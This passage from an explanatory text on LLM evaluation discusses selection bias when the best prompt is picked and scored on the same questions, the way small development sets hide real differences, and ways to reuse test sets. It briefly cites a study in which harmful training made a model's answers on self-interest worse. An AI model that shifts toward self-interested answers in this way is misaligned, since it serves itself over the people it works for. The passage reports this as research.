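Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in prompt tuning in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They picked the winning prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Averaged over ten such splits, the scores in their tables were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they picked and scored the winner on the same questions. They also report a larger gap: on the questions used to pick it, the winner scored 1 to 3 points above their reference value on average. This larger gap overstates the effect because the reference gives nearly equal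 weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so much of the gap is the difference between the best prompt and a typical one.

That bias is small, but it can be larger with fewer questions or when someone picks a result because it stands out. Kaplan's first, small run suggested that harmful training made a model's answers on self-interest about 18 points worse. Kaplan chose to study that behavior further partly because the effect was so large, wrote new questions, and found a 12-point drop.

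Small development sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the examples used to develop them, but differed by more than 8 points on 120 new ones.

The used variants are still useful for development. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and moving each one to development after a round of testing. Dwork and colleagues make a test set last longer by revealing as little as possible about the results. With their method, the analyst normally learns only whether a result on the training data holds up on the held-out data, and sees any numbers only with noise added. The tutor's developers could do something similar by having a colleague keep the final variants and report only whether a fix passed. Without the method's added safeguards, though, even those answers will eventually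 reveal too much about the variants.
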